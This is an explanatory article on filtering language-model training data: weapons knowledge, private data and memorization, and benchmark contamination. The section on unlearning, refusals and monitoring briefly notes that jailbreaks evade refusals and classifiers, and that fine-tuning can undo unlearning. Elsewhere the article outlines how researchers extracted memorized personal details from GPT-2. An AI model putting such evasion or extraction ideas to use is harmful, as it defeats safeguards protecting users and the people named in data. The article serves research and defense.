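# Filtering AI training data: what to withhold, what to keep, and how removing harmful content can backfire

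## How training data is filtered

Training data filtering is the removal of selected text from a language model's training data before the model is trained. A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train it on trillions of tokens from web pages, code, books and scientific papers, adjusting its billions of numerical parameters to improve its predictions. The model gets most of its abilities from this text, so developers can partly control those abilities by choosing the text.

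Much filtering is only about quality. Developers remove duplicates, spam and garbled pages because they expect a model to learn more from clean text. This may not hold for large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered web text gives better results than the cleaned versions once the model is big enough and trains for long enough. Content filters remove even well-written text because of what a model would learn from it: people's private details, the answers to tests that developers use to measure models, descriptions of the software that runs and monitors the model, weapons recipes, insults and threats. Researchers disagree about how well content filtering works, and about whether a model handles harmful text worse if it has never been trained on any. Both disputes depend on details of how the filters operate.

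### The stages of training

Developers train a modern model in stages, each starting from the result of the one before. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the amount of data used to train a large one. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This stage uses most of the computing power and supplies most of the knowledge. In midtraining, the model continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of more carefully chosen text, such as long documents, worked reasoning and code. These two stages produce a base model, which will continue any text but is not yet an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers, or by letting it attempt tasks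 and adjusting it towards the attempts that score well.

The amount of training data can fall steeply from one stage to the next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 45 billion tokens for post-training in the same model family, less than 1% of the total.

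Midtraining data needs a filter too, because it is richer in specialist material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for text related to biological weapons. At the same setting, it removed 0.94% of their pretraining documents and 2.02% of their midtraining documents, and nearly a third of the midtraining text was academic or encyclopaedic. Midtraining can also undo a pretraining filter, because a model may need very little text to learn a subject that was removed earlier. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without any feedback on how to answer a check, then restored the feedback. The models reached the target level on less than 1% of the text that a fresh model needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted training.

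Developers can also filter each training stage differently. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10 trillion tokens of general pretraining, followed by another trillion on the part of the same corpus that passed a much stricter quality filter. The types of sources also change between stages, so a filter tuned on web pages has to handle other material. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the midtraining of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, reused filtered web pages and academic papers from pretraining and added instruction data, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and curated mathematics. In post-training, developers often worry about overlap with earlier data. Ettinger and colleagues checked one set of reinforcement-learning problems against their earlier training data and removed the overlaps, so that a rise in scores would reflect the training method and not leaked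 text.

### From a definition to a cleaned corpus

A program can't apply a definition as vague as "dangerous biology", so developers define the unwanted content with examples of documents to remove and similar-looking documents to keep. The subject of the documents to remove is called the forget domain, and everything the model should still learn is called the retain domain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the retain domain. Someone has to decide whether a paper about vaccine storage counts as medicine or biology. No later step corrects a bad decision, because developers measure the filter's accuracy against these same labels.

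Authors can mark a document for exclusion from training data with a canary string, a unique code that developers can search for. BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models, includes one because a test score means little if the model was trained on the answers. Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to stay away, but the file doesn't protect copies of a page on other sites, whereas a canary string is copied along with the text. Both tools work only if developers cooperate, but a canary string can reveal when a developer hasn't filtered it out. If a model can recite the string, some text containing it was in the training data. Users have reported that a Claude model and the base model of GPT-4 can recite the BIG-bench string. This doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data, because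 people also quote the string when they discuss it.

Documents without a label have to be classified by their text, and doing this carefully for several hundred million documents takes a lot of compute. The first screen is therefore a crude text search, which takes almost no compute, for terms on a blocklist. These are terms that seldom occur outside the forget domain. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract about 6,000 such terms from their example papers and flagged any document that contained at least two. More than 90% of documents passed without further review.

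Flagged documents go to a classifier, a small model trained on the labelled examples, which reads the whole passage and scores how likely it is to be unwanted, from 0 to 1. Unlike a word search, the classifier can distinguish a virology protocol from a news story that happens to name two viruses. It is less reliable on kinds of text missing from its training examples. A classifier trained only on scientific papers may miss the same facts in an exam question or a lecture transcript, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their papers in those forms and added the results to the training set. Documents that the blocklist misses never reach the classifier, so the pipeline misses those as well as any that the classifier wrongly clears. If the blocklist flags 98% of the unwanted documents and the classifier confirms 97% of those, the pipeline catches 95%.

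The developer then sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105. If the classifier's scores are read as literal probabilities, this removes even documents with little more than a 1% chance of being unwanted. The filter removed about 5% of their midtraining documents, and a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%.

Most filters remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, so the model learned nothing from the flagged words but still trained on the rest of the document. This method loses less harmless text for the same effect.

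After filtering, developers restore the training set to its original size by repeating some of the remaining text or adding new documents. Otherwise the model may turn out weaker just because it trained on less text, and developers couldn't tell whether the missing subject or the smaller amount of text was responsible. If a biology filter removes thousands of scientific papers and general web pages replace them, the model loses knowledge of science as well as weapons. O'Brien and colleagues filled one of their midtraining sets with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Their whole pipeline, applied to both stages of training, added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

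### What the threshold costs

Recall and precision measure a filter's errors. Recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that was unwanted.

Suppose a corpus holds one million documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, are unwanted. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 9,500 unwanted documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of removed documents that were unwanted, is only 16%. It also misses 500 unwanted documents. Precision is low because harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate removes far more harmless documents than unwanted ones.

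Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described. The other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Unwanted caught | Harmless flagged | Total removed | Precision | Unwanted left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8,000 (80%) | 9,900 (1%) | 17,900 | 45% | 2,000 |
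| Middle | 9,500 (95%) | 49,500 (5%) | 59,000 | 16% | 500 |
| Strict | 9,900 (99%) | 148,500 (15%) | 158,400 | 6% | 100 |

Moving from the lenient filter setting to the middle one removes about 26 more harmless documents for each extra unwanted one caught, and moving from the middle setting to the strict one removes nearly 250. Only a better classifier can both remove fewer harmless documents and miss fewer unwanted ones. The harmless documents removed are the ones that most resemble the target, so a filter that removes 5% of all harmless text may remove half the text in a neighbouring field.

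Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. On a test set in which a third of the documents were unwanted, the middle filter would have 90% precision with the same error rates. O'Brien and colleagues report 98% recall for their blocklist and a precision of 44% or 58%, depending on the test set, and more than a third of the documents in both sets were unwanted. But many of the harmless documents in those sets were biology papers, which are far harder to tell apart from the target than an average web page. On the open web, the target is rarer, which would lower precision, but the harmless documents are easier to recognize, which would raise it, so we can't work out the precision there from the test figures.

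How much harm do 500 missed documents do? Marosi and Antal offer a way to estimate it. They kept a fraction *f* of the training examples for a skill and compared models that had made equal progress on everything else. For answering a check in chess, the odds of a correct response followed a simple mixture:

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(all examples) + (1 − *f*) × odds(no examples)

If a model trained on all the examples is right 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) and a model trained on none is right half the time (odds of 1 to 1), then a filter with 95% recall, which leaves *f* = 0.05, gives mixture odds of 1.9 to 1, or about 66% correct. The lenient filter would leave the model at 82% and the strict one at 54%. The last few points of recall therefore still lower the model's accuracy, though they come with the largest tradeoffs in the table.

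The formula predicted the results for chess and for naming countries' capitals without any fitted constants. It needed fitted constants for other skills, and none of the skills tested is much like laboratory know-how. The chess models also show a limit that no threshold can remove. Some were trained only on games without checks. When a check came up in a new game, they still ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies about 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for models with full training. The rest of the corpus had taught them most of what they needed to choose among legal replies.

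### Unlearning, refusals and monitoring

Filtering is one of several ways to keep a model from giving out harmful information, and the only one that acts before the model has learned it. Unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters to damage or erase the knowledge. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers scan user messages and a deployed model's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous, without changing the model itself.

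All three have known weaknesses, which Rathi and Radford collect from earlier work. Users get around refusals and deployed classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to evade safeguards. Unlearning tends to fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further to recover the capability. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind the biology experiments, gives the intuition for filtering instead: a model that has not learned how to make a bomb is little help to a bomber even if it never refuses. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users who run the model themselves can switch off monitoring and train away refusals.

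Filtering is less flexible than using a classifier. A developer can change a deployed classifier in an afternoon and can exempt a vetted laboratory from it, whereas a filter's effect is built into the model's parameters and is the same for every user. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users, and note that the developer could make the full model by training the filtered one on the missing text. Filtering also does not affect in-context information, which is text that a user pastes into the prompt or that the system finds with a search tool.

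### Knowledge, recognition and disposition

Suppose someone on a forum explains how to set up a fake bank login page while a dozen readers cheer him on. A model trained on the thread can learn the steps (knowledge). It can also learn what talk about fraud looks like, and so get better at recognizing it in later messages (recognition). And because requests for help with fraud get eager answers in the thread, the model can pick up a tendency to answer them eagerly too (disposition). A filter that deletes the thread removes all three.

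Filtering harmful text can affect a model's knowledge, its dispositions, and its ability to recognize harmful content, though the developer may have wanted to remove only one of these. Developers filter out weapons recipes to remove knowledge. They filter out toxic text to change a disposition, since an insult contains no secret, and they would usually prefer to keep recognition, because an assistant has to notice abuse to respond to it sensibly. O'Brien and colleagues draw part of this distinction when speculating about why filtering seems to work better for biology than for toxicity. They suggest that knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, while propensities such as rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, can emerge without precise knowledge. Recognition is separate from both, since a person can see that a question concerns nerve agents without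 knowing how to make one.

Documents carry knowledge, recognition and disposition in very different proportions. A laboratory protocol is nearly all knowledge. A newspaper report of a poisoning carries little knowledge and a fair amount of recognition, and a bank's warning to its customers about fake login pages teaches both recognition and a disposition to be careful. A blocklist cannot separate the warning from the forum thread, because the two share a vocabulary, and a classifier trained to detect the subject may not do much better. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar limit in their own classifier. It detects text related to medical knowledge, as a proxy for text that makes a model more capable at medicine, so it can miss a passage that has a large effect on that capability.

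## Private data

Most filters for private data look for personally identifiable information, meaning details such as a name, a phone number or an email address that single out one person. A program can search for these details, but they don't define privacy well. A search for phone numbers can match a company's switchboard as well as somebody's home, and a paragraph about a neighbour's divorce may contain no identifier for a filter to find. Many privacy researchers instead start from contextual integrity, the idea that people share information in a particular setting and expect it to stay there, so moving it elsewhere can violate their privacy even if it was never secret. On this view, private data is information about an identifiable person that would break those expectations if a model repeated it to anyone who asked.

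In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output one person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. That person had posted the details publicly as the contact for a software project, but only people with questions about the software had any reason to use them.

A leaked email is an easier case because the writer agreed to share it with only one recipient, no matter how many copies are now on the web. Those copies make the email more likely to end up in a model. Researchers now use the internal email of Enron, the collapsed energy company, as a standard dataset, and the Pile, a large public training corpus, includes it.

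Whether a public figure's illness is private depends on how it became known. If a minister announces her own cancer, it is news, and a model that lacks it will be wrong about recent politics. If a nurse leaked the diagnosis, it is private, even though a newspaper might print the same sentence in both cases. Users' chats with an assistant can also contain private information about other people. The user may have ticked a box that allows training, but a friend whose breakup they discuss has not agreed to it.

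The argument for leaving private data out of training has four premises: models memorize some of the text they train on, other people can extract it, the people it describes did not agree to this, and developers cannot reliably remove it from a model afterwards. If all four hold, the safest way to protect people is to remove their data before training. The argument also assumes that removal does little harm to the model's abilities, which is plausible for phone numbers and less so for medical histories.

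### What models memorize

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorization as a model encoding particular training sequences in its parameters, so that it gives them a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce them. The usual test is to give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it continues with the exact text of the rest. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable.

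Training rewards a model for memorizing private data. The model lowers its prediction error on most text by learning grammar and facts, but no general pattern predicts the digits of a stranger's phone number, so it can only get them right by memorizing them.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an outsider could exploit memorization without access to the training data. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and ranked the samples by several signs of memorization. One measure compared GPT-2's confidence in a text with how much an ordinary file compressor could shrink it. Text that GPT-2 predicts confidently but that compresses poorly is probably memorized. OpenAI helped them confirm that 604 of the 1,800 samples they selected came from the training data. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the memorized pages had since disappeared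 from the web.

Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. One page in GPT-2's training data listed the same Reddit links many times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced half of those links, and the smallest reproduced none.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured this more systematically on the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share of their test passages by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it: the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when given 450. These shares are high because the researchers deliberately overrepresented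 repeated text in their sample. From a random sample, they estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable. An outsider rarely has 450 tokens of the page they want to extract, but an auditor who tests only short prompts will miss much of what the model has memorized.

Later work mostly agrees that larger models memorize more. *Shared Path* (2025) reports that exact memorization rose from 0.32% in a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters to 1.56% in one with 13 billion, although in another family the largest model memorized less than a smaller one. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, also found that extraction of email addresses and phone numbers grows with model size and repetition. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile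 by hand, then prompted the Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, including about 20% of the email addresses but only 3% of the ordinary US phone numbers. Even the smallest model they tried, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

All of these models are small and several years old. Researchers keep using them because their training data is public. Most developers of newer models don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't run the same count.

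### How much of it is guessing

A model can produce a correct email address it never trained on. Given the prompt "write to Maria Lopez at", for example, it could reasonably guess maria.lopez@gmail.com. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that guesses like this explain most of the reported leakage. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. For each email address or phone number, they measured the overlap between the prompt and the answer, on a scale where 1 means the prompt already contains the whole answer.

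Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap between the prompt and the email address was 0.90 when the model was right and 0.50 when it was wrong. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. The models could also complete addresses that were missing from their training data if the prompt contained strong enough hints.

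*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a training passage doesn't prove memorization until researchers have compared it with similar passages that the model never trained on. Carlini, Lee and colleagues had made a similar comparison by giving the GPT-Neo prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Guessing therefore accounts for a small part of apparent memorization in general, though probably a larger part for email addresses, which follow conventions.

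Subramani and colleagues found that a model completed 20% of email addresses, while Luo and colleagues found 1%. The training data is a more likely cause of this gap than guessing, since both figures include guesses. Carlini, Lee and colleagues also tested the OPT models, whose corpus overlapped with the Pile but had its duplicates removed. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The researchers couldn't tell whether removing duplicates or the different mix of text was responsible.

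The near-zero figure from Luo and colleagues is also a lower bound. Their test discards any prompt that overlaps heavily with the answer, and people's names usually appear near their email addresses, so the test excludes cases of memorization as well as guesses.

The distinction matters for filtering because deleting an address from the training data won't stop a model from guessing it. Filtering protects details that nobody could guess, such as a phone number or a diagnosis. Going by the Pythia results, phone numbers are also among the details that models reproduce least often.

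*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) goes further and calls verbatim repetition of pretraining data an overrated threat, especially for text that appears fewer than four times. Carlini, Lee and colleagues likewise found that their models rarely memorized text that appeared only once. But personal details are often repeated more than people expect. The GPT-2 attack recovered random strings that each occurred in only one document, but that document repeated the string at least ten times. In a mailing list archive, a phone number in someone's email signature appears again with every message they send.

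### Consent and later removal

Few people whose details are on the web have agreed to their use in training. Data-protection law gives them some rights afterwards, including the right under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask for erasure in certain circumstances. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that language models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous. To claim anonymity, a developer must show that the likelihood of anyone extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Extraction tests like those above therefore bear directly on a developer's legal position. A developer also needs a legal basis for using personal data in training. It can rely on its legitimate interests only if the processing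 is necessary for them and people's rights do not outweigh them.

Removal requests are hard to act on after a model has been trained. The simplest measure is to block memorized text in the model's output, but *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes earlier work in which a filter caught every verbatim copy and users still got the information by asking for it in a slightly different style. A developer can also try to suppress the memorized text inside the model. Even if that works, *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that how well a model recites a passage doesn't necessarily predict whether it will output the information in response to an ordinary question.

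Models can also reproduce memorized text that they seemed to have forgotten. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and other models on text containing email addresses and tracked those addresses during training. The models forgot some addresses, then produced them again after training on text with overlapping names. The most dependable remedy is to delete the data and train again, which for a large model means repeating months of work. Developers would have to batch deletion requests, so people would wait to have their data removed.

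### What the remedies achieve

Removing duplicates is the easiest remedy, and developers usually do it anyway to improve quality. Carlini, Lee and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web corpus with and without repeated passages. For passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, removing exact repeats cut the share that the models memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit disappeared for passages that appeared more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes catches every version of a widely copied text, and near-copies also cause memorization. Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of each phone number in the corpus.

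Scrubbing deletes identifiers or replaces them with placeholders. Developers mostly use search patterns to find identifiers in a pretraining corpus, because models that recognize names and numbers are too slow. Email addresses suit this method well. Subramani and colleagues' patterns flagged 16.4 million strings in the Pile as email addresses, and they estimate from a hand-checked sample that 12.6 million were real. Of the 1.28 million strings flagged as ordinary US phone numbers, they estimate that only about 278,000 were real. One false match was 2147483647, a limit that often appears in code and starts with 214, the area code for Dallas. The study measured only precision, the share of flagged strings that were real, so the number of real details the patterns missed is unknown.

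Details without a fixed format are harder to find. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that a scrubber left nearly half of all location mentions in place. The scrubber also masked some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth, so the training data for a medical model could lose dosages while still including patients' towns.

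Differential privacy takes a different approach and limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. During training, the developer caps each record's influence on every update and adds enough random noise to hide what is left. A number called ε (epsilon) expresses the strength of the guarantee. If *D* is the training set and *D′* is the same set without one record, then for any result:

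P(result | *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(result | *D′*)

With differential privacy at ε = 0.1, one web page can raise the probability that the model outputs a certain phone number by at most about 11%. Practical versions allow a tiny probability that this bound fails. If the number is on 50 pages, the combined bound uses ε = 5, which permits a 148-fold increase. Differential privacy therefore works poorly for widely copied details unless the developer treats everything about one person as a single record. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues point out that web text lacks the labels needed to do this.

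Differential privacy also weakens the model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Gemma model trained this way from the start, the largest open-weight model of its kind at the time. Its developers detected no memorization in their tests, but it was less capable than ordinary models. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how compute, privacy and usefulness trade off in such training, so developers can at least estimate the loss of capability in advance.

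### When removal exposes other people

Removing one person's data can make someone else's easier to extract. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) first showed this with image classifiers. The researchers used an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set, and tuned it so that it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of images from outside the set. It identified 1.5% of the 50,000 training images. Most of these were among the 5,000 most exposed images, which were generally odd or mislabelled. The attack identified only 0.1% of the other 45,000.

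They then removed the 5,000 images and trained new models on the rest. The exposure rate among the remaining images rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, which shows that an image's exposure doesn't depend only on the image itself. The new rate was still below the original overall rate of 1.5%. The rise seems to have happened because images are exposed when they are unusual, and removing the strangest ones makes the next strangest stand out. Removing 5,000 random images didn't have this effect, and neither did the smaller size of the training set.

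Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result and tried to extract addresses with 25,000 fixed prompts. Then they deleted every address they had extracted, went back to the original GPT-2 and fine-tuned it again. The same prompts now extracted new addresses, and only after four rounds did they produce no more. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually easy for GPT-2 to predict in the first round, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones too. To rule out chance, Borkar and colleagues also retrained models on the unchanged data, which exposed fewer new addresses.

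Adding data can also expose people. Borkar and colleagues extracted 57 addresses after fine-tuning GPT-2 on half of their addresses, and 283 after fine-tuning it on all of them. Some of the increase came from addresses that were already in the smaller set, and in the worst case extraction of these rose about 7.5-fold. Shared names were a large part of the cause. In a related experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. When the researchers repeated the training without later text containing similar names, only 10 of the 177 became extractable.

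These findings favour filtering whole categories of private data before training over removing records one at a time. If having more addresses in the data makes each one easier to extract, removing most of them should also protect those that the filter misses. Deleting only the addresses that have already been extracted leaves the rest in the data, including those that would be extracted next. The total number of leaked addresses can then fall even as a few people's addresses become extractable for the first time.

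### Context, and whether a model needs real examples

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022) objects to the whole approach of looking for identifiers. Privacy depends on who shared something, with whom and on what understanding, but a scrubber processes only the words. It would delete the phone number in a plumber's advertisement and keep a detailed account of a colleague's breakdown. A model can also create privacy violations that appear in no single document. GPT-2 once wrote a news story about a real murder that named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer.

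Rewriting documents to remove their distinctive details partly meets this objection, since those details can identify a person even without a name. But a rewriting model would still have to judge which details are distinctive. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that people intended for fully public use, now and in the future. Taken literally, that would rule out much of the web, and intentions are hard to verify, but the rule is still useful for choosing sources. Many of the sensitive passages that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted came from sites known for hosting such material, including Pastebin, where people post text anonymously. A developer can exclude whole sites like these, as well as leaked archives, without classifying individual sentences.

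The argument that a model handles harmful text better after training on some of it partly applies to private data. An assistant should notice when a user pastes in a stranger's medical record, but it may not if it has never trained on one. The model needs to learn what such records look like, but the examples can be made up, because a phone number or patient file has the same format whether or not the patient exists. To know that an employer shouldn't see the file, the model needs to understand social norms, which it can learn from laws, advice columns and novels.

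The direct test would be to train one model on real records and another on invented ones, then compare how well they spot private details. Without that test, invented identities look like a reasonable substitute, with some risks. Models memorize them too. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports extracting personal details from a Llama model after fine-tuning it on synthetic financial documents. Reciting an invented bank customer's address harms nobody unless a real person has the same address. Results from Borkar and colleagues also suggest that adding thousands of invented email addresses built from common names may make it easier to extract real addresses with similar names that the filter missed. Unusual names would reduce the overlap but make the examples less like the data the model is supposed to recognize.

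## Answers to evaluations

Developers remove the answers to evaluations from training data to keep their measurements accurate. An evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. The score should predict how well a model will do on similar work it has never seen, but it no longer does if the model has trained on the test. Researchers call this contamination, and it takes several forms.

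GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes a question about how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The simplest form of contamination is a training document that contains this question and its answer, 624. Another is a paraphrase that uses the same calculation but changes the wording, names or language. A third is a published solution, which may not include the question. For a programming test, this could be a project's public code that already contains the required fix. Practising on other word problems that don't give away the answer about James also raises scores, but it teaches the model something it can use outside the test.

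### What leaked answers do to a score

Suppose a model can solve 50% of questions it has never seen, and it has memorized the answers to 20% of a test. On a test of 100 questions, it gets the 20 memorized ones right and half of the other 80, so it scores 60%. If *p* is the share of unseen questions it can solve and *m* is the share it has memorized:

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*

A rival model that solves 55% of unseen questions and has memorized none scores 55%, so it ranks second despite being the better model. Anyone who knew *m* could correct the other model's score, but outsiders rarely have the training data, and even the developer knows only which questions were in the data, not which ones the model memorized.

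Paraphrases and published solutions have the same effect, because the model only has to recall the answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which masked or otherwise altered copies of test questions helped almost as much as clean data from the same domain.

The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. If the model could have solved them anyway, the leak doesn't change its score. This may be why contamination doesn't always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in each of six multiple-choice benchmarks were contaminated. Models did clearly better on the contaminated questions in two of them, ARC and HellaSwag, but hardly any better in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

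### How developers look for contamination

The usual check is to search for text that occurs in both the training data and the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such a search takes little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. *FLUX* (2026) describes searching about 62 million documents for text from nine benchmarks and finding 243 contaminated documents, nearly half of them with MMLU questions. But this method finds only exact and nearly exact copies. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that it misses paraphrases and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark.

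Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much decontamination misses. They searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for text close in meaning to the questions in two programming benchmarks, and had a language model judge whether each match set the same task or supplied the key idea. They found at least one such match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming contests. When they ran published decontamination methods on the matches, the best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches. All the methods together removed 11% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches.

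The figure for MBPP needs some caution, because the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as different. With hundreds of candidates per problem, such errors could produce a false match for almost any problem. A second model rechecked the matches to reduce this error. MBPP is also elementary. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large body of code will contain one. Filtering out every such function would remove much of what a model needs to learn programming.

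Spiesberger and colleagues also found that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. A simple text search should have caught this overlap. The Olmo team had reported scores on the benchmark and has since fixed the error.

Comparing texts by meaning catches more, but it takes far more compute. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That is practical for a small post-training set, but Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to prepare their 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Searching for canary strings takes less compute, but someone who copies a single question into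 a blog post may leave out the string.

Outsiders without the training data can still test whether a model has memorized evaluation questions, for example by hiding a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and asking the model to fill it in. Some commercial models guessed the exact missing option often enough to suggest that they had memorized the questions. A model that can't reproduce the option may still have learned the answers, because it can use information that it can't recite.

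### Comparison with new questions

Another approach is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. A model that has only learned the old answers should do worse on the new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to the originals by number of steps and size of answer.

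The comparison means little unless the two tests are equally hard, and several checks suggest that they are. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved about the same number of problems from each set in 15 minutes. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both.

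Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and scores in the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every model size. The models whose scores dropped most also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests they had partly memorized it. But the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models could reason well enough to solve the problems whether or not they had trained on them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company probably hadn't cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

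A version of this method that needs fewer resources compares a model's accuracy on questions about events before and after the end of its training data. Lower accuracy on the later questions can suggest that the model memorized the earlier ones, but Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. Accuracy over time followed a very different pattern on questions generated by a language model than on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. A drop may therefore reflect the wording, and the lack of a drop doesn't rule out memorization.

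### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming ability. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The bug reports and fixes are public, and AI developers train their models on public code, so a model can learn an answer from a project's history even if the developer has removed every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

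OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit from that February. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit information about it from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each model could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the repair, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the official repairs while writing its prompts, so another model checked the strongest cases for prompts that gave away the answer.

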